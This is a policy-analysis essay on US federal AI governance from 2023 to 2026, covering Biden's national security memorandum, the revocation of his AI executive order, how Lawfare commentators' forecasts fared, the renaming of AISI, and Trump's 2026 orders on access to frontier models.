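"High impact" uses, the category below prohibited uses, include tracking people in real time by their biometrics and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency must weigh the expected benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It may go ahead only if the benefits meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Every agency must have a chief AI officer and send the national security adviser a yearly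 inventory of its high-impact uses.

The chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year, and may renew the waiver. One permitted ground is that the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it to the national security adviser within three days. An agency needs a waiver only to skip a practice, so Parrish and colleagues are slightly wrong when they write that agencies justify high-risk AI through a waiver program.

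Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to start following the practices, which put the deadline three months into the next president's term. Only two of the memorandum's own dated tasks were due before the inauguration, and both were to set up groups of officials.

### Gavoor on adoption and restraint

Gavoor's main point in Frazier and colleagues was that private companies had built AI. The government had funded or developed nuclear power, rocketry, stealth aircraft and much of computing, and had organized its military buying around that role. He called AI the first technology of this kind led by the private sector. "First" is too strong, since private inventors also built the first airplanes, but the government did now have to adapt something that it had not designed and that changed faster than its weapons programs. Gavoor gave the example of a guided missile whose hardware stays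 the same for years while its software changes perhaps every month to keep up with enemy jamming.

Gavoor called procurement "the sleeper in all of this". Ordinary procurement rules are slow because they promote competition and thoroughness, and he expected faster buying to make it harder to prevent lock-in, where a few suppliers become difficult to replace. The White House had anticipated the problem and told a working group to recommend simpler rules that would let companies without experienced contracting teams compete, and to encourage systems that work together. But the group had 210 days to produce recommendations, and the regulators who received them only had to consider proposing changes. CSIS also warned that agencies had known about their problems with hiring and buying for years and had struggled to fix them.

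In Just Security, Drexel criticized the memorandum's focus on frontier models, arguing that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with them and that the memorandum did little to support those uses.

Gavoor saw a tension in the memorandum between "fully leaning forward on national security" and restraint. M-24-10 had already left civilian agencies unsure how to use AI confidently while testing it heavily. The memorandum pushed national security agencies much harder toward advanced systems but kept many of the same precautions. Gavoor thought the drafters had also wanted to reassure technology workers, some of whom had been reluctant to help the government with certain uses of AI.

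Sullivan denied that the two aims conflicted. In his speech introducing the memorandum, he argued that safeguards would speed up adoption because officials are slower to use a system when they are unsure whether it is safe. CSIS added that clear rules protect staff who fear breaking a regulation they have never heard of. Both arguments are plausible when uncertainty is what slows adoption, but they fail when the safeguard itself takes time. The waiver for an "unacceptable impediment" shows that the drafters expected such cases.

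Lawfare's automatically generated transcript contains two wrong dates. Gavoor dates M-24-10 to April 26, adding "if I recall", but OMB issued it on March 28, the date the White House gives in the memorandum. He also puts the 270-day mark in mid-to-late June instead of on July 26, which makes the wait between draft and release look about a month longer than it was.

### The ACLU's objection and ITI's welcome

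Parrish and colleagues close with two reactions. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, praised AISI's prominent role and expected it to bring government and companies together on research. The ACLU complained that national security agencies were "left to police themselves".

ITI and the ACLU were judging different parts of the memorandum. ITI liked the voluntary arrangement for testing companies' models, while the ACLU was worried about what agencies would do with AI. The White House stated that AISI's responsibilities do not extend to evaluating systems for the government's own national security use, so a stronger AISI would not address the ACLU's objection.

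Some of the framework's safeguards provide partly independent oversight. Where practicable, a reviewer who did not help develop a high-impact system must evaluate it. Privacy and civil liberties officials report directly to the agency's head or principal deputy, and staff can report misuse through protected channels. But all these people work for the executive branch, and the reviewer may be the same chief AI officer who grants waivers. Patel pointed out in Just Security that similar offices at Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling, because they had weak powers and little support from their leaders.

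Departments must publish the number of waivers each year, and oversight officials must release as much of their annual reports as secrecy allows. Civil society groups had asked for far more in a July letter published by the Brennan Center (2024). They wanted the government to disclose which systems the memorandum covered, how agencies used them and what safeguards applied. The inventory of high-impact uses contains much of this information, but agencies do not have to publish it.

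The ACLU was mostly right about outside oversight. Toomey noted that neither document mentions the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, observed that the memorandum does not require any report to Congress. The framework does provide for some oversight indirectly, because privacy officers must describe every waiver in the regular reports that a 2007 law already requires them to send to Congress and the oversight board. Lawmakers could learn why an agency had skipped a safeguard, unless officials first removed the details to protect intelligence sources.

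The framework is weakest in protecting the people these systems affect. It provides notice and human review like those in M-24-10 only to service members, federal employees and people with a federal job offer. If software wrongly marks a traveler as a threat, the traveler has no right to be told. The framework suggests that oversight officials make sure their agency can handle complaints about AI, but few people will complain about a system they do not know exists.

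## Predictions about the order's survival, and its revocation in January 2025

### The promise to repeal

Within weeks of the order's signing, Trump began promising to end it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel it "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, as quoted by Fortune (2024). In its place, the party offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Trump campaign did not answer Fortune's request for details.

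Some of the pressure came from investors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on the board of Meta, objected to the extra scrutiny of models above a computing threshold and feared that "onerous regulations" would hold the country back while China advanced. His partner Ben Horowitz read the platform's pledge aloud on their podcast and called it a good plan. The two had discussed their proposals with Trump at a dinner. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, told a Senate hearing that month that premature regulation would entrench the largest technology companies. That concern doesn't apply well to the reporting duty, which fell almost entirely on those companies.

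There were also reasons to expect continuity. Trump had signed two AI orders in his first term. The second, Executive Order 13960, promoted "trustworthy" AI in the federal government, and Biden had kept it. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade association for software companies, told Fortune that the two administrations' approaches had "a lot of similarity".

### Gavoor's forecasts before the election

Aram Gavoor made Lawfare's most detailed forecast in a conversation with Kevin Frazier recorded on October 25, 2024, eleven days before the election. He read aloud the Republican pledge to repeal the order. He saw "some non-zero risk" that the National Security Memorandum would disappear if Trump won, because it followed from the order, but he said much of the policy would "undoubtedly" survive. He considered keeping the United States ahead in AI and using AI within government to be largely nonpartisan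 aims, and he expected both parties to support visas for AI specialists.

Gavoor considered the civil rights provisions the most vulnerable. He cited two prohibitions from the framework issued with the memorandum. One restricts the use of AI to infer a person's emotions, and the other bars agencies from inferring traits such as religion, race or gender identity from biometric data alone. He called these "pure policy calls", unlike the framework's reminders to obey the Constitution. He expected Republicans to look at them, but thought Harris might strengthen the civil rights provisions.

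Gavoor also said the policy could outlast the documents if agencies changed how they worked and companies treated the memorandum as a sign of what the government wanted to buy. But this would take time, and he warned that after a change of party one should "look in the first two weeks for a lot of things being rescinded". Both predictions could be right, because an agency can keep a practice after the instruction behind it is rescinded. Agencies and companies, however, had less than three months to adapt to the memorandum before the inauguration.

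He was least certain about AISI. Because no statute supported it, he said it might survive or vanish on the first day, which is too hedged to count as a forecast. He preferred a weak advisory body that Congress would have to renew every two years.

Lawfare seems to have published no comparable forecast between the election and the inauguration. Others were as unsure as Gavoor. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported in December that AISI had supporters in both parties. Shaw's *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025) noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day.

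### The revocation and Frazier's notice

On January 20, 2025, Trump kept his promise and revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which lists it fifty-ninth among 78 orders and memoranda. He gave no reason specific to AI. The opening section of Executive Order 14148, as printed in the Federal Register, attacks Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate.

Lawfare's three-paragraph notice, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), appeared the next morning. Frazier described risk mitigation as the core of the revoked order. He named the reporting requirements for large developers, the plan for AISI to check that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society, and the measures to protect the public when agencies used AI. He expected Trump to focus less on safeguards and more on growth, and thought any new order would probably omit protections related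 to privacy, misinformation and bias.

Frazier also noticed that Trump had left in place Biden's January 14, 2025, order on building data centers and their power supply. He suggested that Trump may have kept it because he wanted the AI industry to grow. The orders Trump revoked include one that Biden signed two days later, so the data center order's late date does not explain why it survived.

The notice is right about Trump's direction but overstates the revocation's immediate effect. Its subheading states that the revocation "reverses" the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models, yet AISI still existed that morning. The notice also doesn't mention that Trump had ordered a separate review of what agencies had done under the revoked orders.

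Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies by the end of the week, without waiting for the review. According to a Brookings commentary, Trump might have had to repeal the whole order because he had promised to, but he could instead have revised the disputed parts, such as the reliance on the Defense Production Act. Full repeal, according to the commentary, damaged the bipartisanship that stable rules for investors depend on.

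### What revocation did to each kind of output

Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions but does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under powers Congress gave them. This is why Trump, in section 3(b) of his revocation order, told the heads of two White House policy councils to review those actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate.

The revocation immediately ended the order's direct instructions to agencies, but it did not undo the tasks they had completed. Homeland Security, for instance, was no longer under presidential order to turn NIST's risk framework into guidelines for infrastructure operators. Commerce was no longer instructed to collect developers' reports "on an ongoing basis", and BIS had sent out only one survey by then. Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, so he or a later president could use it to order another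 survey.

The two proposed rules were not yet binding, so Commerce could withdraw them, finalize them or leave them pending. BIS had written the quarterly reporting proposal to carry out section 4.2, so the revocation removed its main purpose. The cloud proposal was in a stronger position because it also carried out Trump's own order of January 19, 2021, which he did not revoke.

A final rule has the force of law, and to repeal one, an agency usually has to propose a new rule and take comments on it. Defense One (2024) counted among the order's results a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programs apply to AI. Revoking the order did not repeal that rule, because the rule's authority came from a statute.

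The published guidelines were voluntary from the start. AISI's draft on misuse risks remained available to developers, though the agency could withdraw it without a formal procedure. M-24-10 was binding on civilian agencies and stayed in force until OMB replaced it. Trump accepted this three days after the revocation, when he told OMB to revise the memo.

The NSM was a separate document that Biden had signed, and revoking the order did not revoke it. Trump's list of revocations includes several presidential memoranda but not this one. In section 3(c), he gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind, so he was treating them as still in effect. Gavoor got this wrong when he returned to Lawfare that week in *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2025). He reasoned that the memorandum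 was "premised on" the order and had therefore "presumably" been revoked with it.

### AISI after the revocation

The Commerce Department created AISI under its own powers as a result of Biden's order, which never mentioned it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it in the institute's *Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order* as born of the order "but not specifically itemized in it". Revoking the order therefore could not abolish AISI. But no statute protected it, and the Commerce Secretary could close it as easily as his predecessor had opened it. Thierer noted that bills pending in Congress would give it a legal basis.

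The more immediate danger was to AISI's staff, which numbered about 30 according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Gavoor drew attention to a memorandum in which the federal personnel office reminded agencies that recent hires were easier to dismiss. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, wrote that virtually all of AISI's staff were recent hires and that mass dismissals would have threatened the institute's existence. The dismissals did not happen, and the personnel office later clarified that it was not telling agencies to fire recent hires.

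In January, Gavoor guessed that Trump would either shrink and change AISI or remove it. Frazier thought that an institute that might slow the release of models would fit poorly with Trump's policy. Commerce kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Lawfare's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes* (2025), a podcast episode from June 11, includes a note that the name had changed since the recording.

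CAISI kept testing models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Commerce announced agreements in early 2026 for CAISI to test frontier models before release. This was the main job Biden had given AISI in the NSM. The job probably survived because AISI, despite Frazier's worry, had no power to delay a release.

### The forecasts against events

| Date | Event | Forecast on Lawfare | Result |
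|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revoked the order | Gavoor, October 2024: many rescissions within two weeks | Correct |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signed Executive Order 14179 | Frazier, January 2025: a new order without safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias | Correct |
| April 3, 2025 | OMB replaced M-24-10 and its guidance on buying AI | Gavoor, January 2025: the post of chief AI officer might not last | Wrong |
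| Early June 2025 | Commerce renamed AISI | Gavoor, January 2025: AISI reduced and modified, or removed | Partly correct |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump revoked the data center order | Gavoor, January 2025: probable revocation, with some ideas kept | Correct |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump replaced the NSM with NSPM-11 | Gavoor, January 2025: the NSM had presumably already fallen | Wrong |

Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a short order that makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told three senior advisers to find every action taken under Biden's order that conflicted with or hindered this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. Trump also asked for an AI action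 plan within 180 days. Gastfriend called the order a "placeholder" until the administration had a strategy.

Gavoor's forecast about civil rights was largely accurate. Trump called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". On January 20 he had also revoked Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, which Gavoor considered a basis for the civil rights parts of Biden's AI policy.

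OMB had 60 days, until March 24, to revise its memoranda, but finished in April. *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had called M-24-10 one of the most important results of Biden's order, so its replacement was a test of how much would last. A guest on a Just Security podcast read the new memoranda as "a continued spur" for agencies to find uses for AI. The chief AI officers also stayed. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program of AI for science, in November 2025, he gave their council a supporting role, as the text of his order in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* shows. Gavoor's reasoning from October fit this outcome better than his guess in January. Agencies had appointed these officials and found work for them, and removing them would not have advanced any of Trump's policies.

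The data center order lasted six months. In January, Gavoor pointed out that its emphasis on clean energy clashed with Trump's orders on fossil fuels, but he thought some version of its ideas would return. Trump's replacement order kept the plan to build on federal land. For power, it lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other sources that can run on demand, but it does not name wind or solar. Frazier's explanation for the reprieve was reasonable but incomplete, because Trump wanted the data centers but not on Biden's terms.

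The NSM remained in effect for more than sixteen months after the order's revocation. The interviewer on the Just Security podcast had listed it among the Biden policies still in place. Trump signed its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on June 5, 2026, according to CFR. The replacement kept two of the NSM's aims. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump wanted closer partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries.

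Trump also required commercial vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports. He imposed the rule less than four months after Hegseth's threat against Anthropic. It limits a supplier's power to switch a system off, which is one consequence of the lock-in Gavoor had warned about, but it does not make the supplier easier to replace.

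### The June 2026 order on access to frontier models

Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump returned to the problem behind section 4.2 of Biden's order: how the government learns about a dangerous model before the public can use it. He had nearly signed an order on May 21. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text.

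Trump signed a version of the leaked draft on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed order "nearly identical" to the draft. Most sections are, but the window for government access changed significantly, from 90 days in the draft, as Frazier and Rozenshtein describe it, to up to 30 days in the signed order. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), accordingly described the signed order as "scaled-back".

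Most of the order concerns the defense of government computers. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the framework for access to models, which differs from Biden's reporting duty in almost every respect:

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Access framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
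| Models covered | Above a published compute threshold | Above a classified threshold of ability in cyberattack and defense |
| What the government gets | Plans, security measures and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Who runs it | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

A developer that takes part gives the government more than Biden demanded, because officials can run their own tests instead of reading the company's results, but a developer can also decline and give it nothing. The framework measures ability directly, which is better than using computing power as a proxy, but the threshold is secret and covers only cyber risks, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. Trump went further than Biden in ruling out control over releases. Under Section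 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for a new model.

The order does not fit well with another argument Gavoor made in January 2025, that Trump was returning to the policy of his first term, before Biden began using AI rules for other purposes. That was a fair account of the government's own use of AI, which was the subject of Trump's first-term Executive Order 13960. But by 2026 Trump was asking companies to let officials examine unreleased models.

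Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote their commentary on May 26, when the order appeared to be dead. They supported the order and took the objections to it seriously. A company that took part would ship later than a rival that did not. CAISI might lack the staff to keep up with new models, and they cited Neil Chilson, the critic from the 2024 House hearing, who had counted six model releases in three months. Officials who helped choose the "trusted partners" for early access could favor some firms over others. They also acknowledged that a voluntary program could become the template for a compulsory one.

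They thought the cybersecurity threat justified accepting these drawbacks. They argued that without a formal process, the government would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no stable rules, and would improvise something harsher after a serious attack. They also noted that Trump's supporters were divided. Days before the canceled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

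Their main conclusion was that a voluntary system was "the ceiling" of frontier AI policy under this administration. They had also worried that there would be no process at all. Trump's signature a week later resolved that worry but kept the system voluntary. Their case for stable, public rules still applied. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September. At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which is also voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
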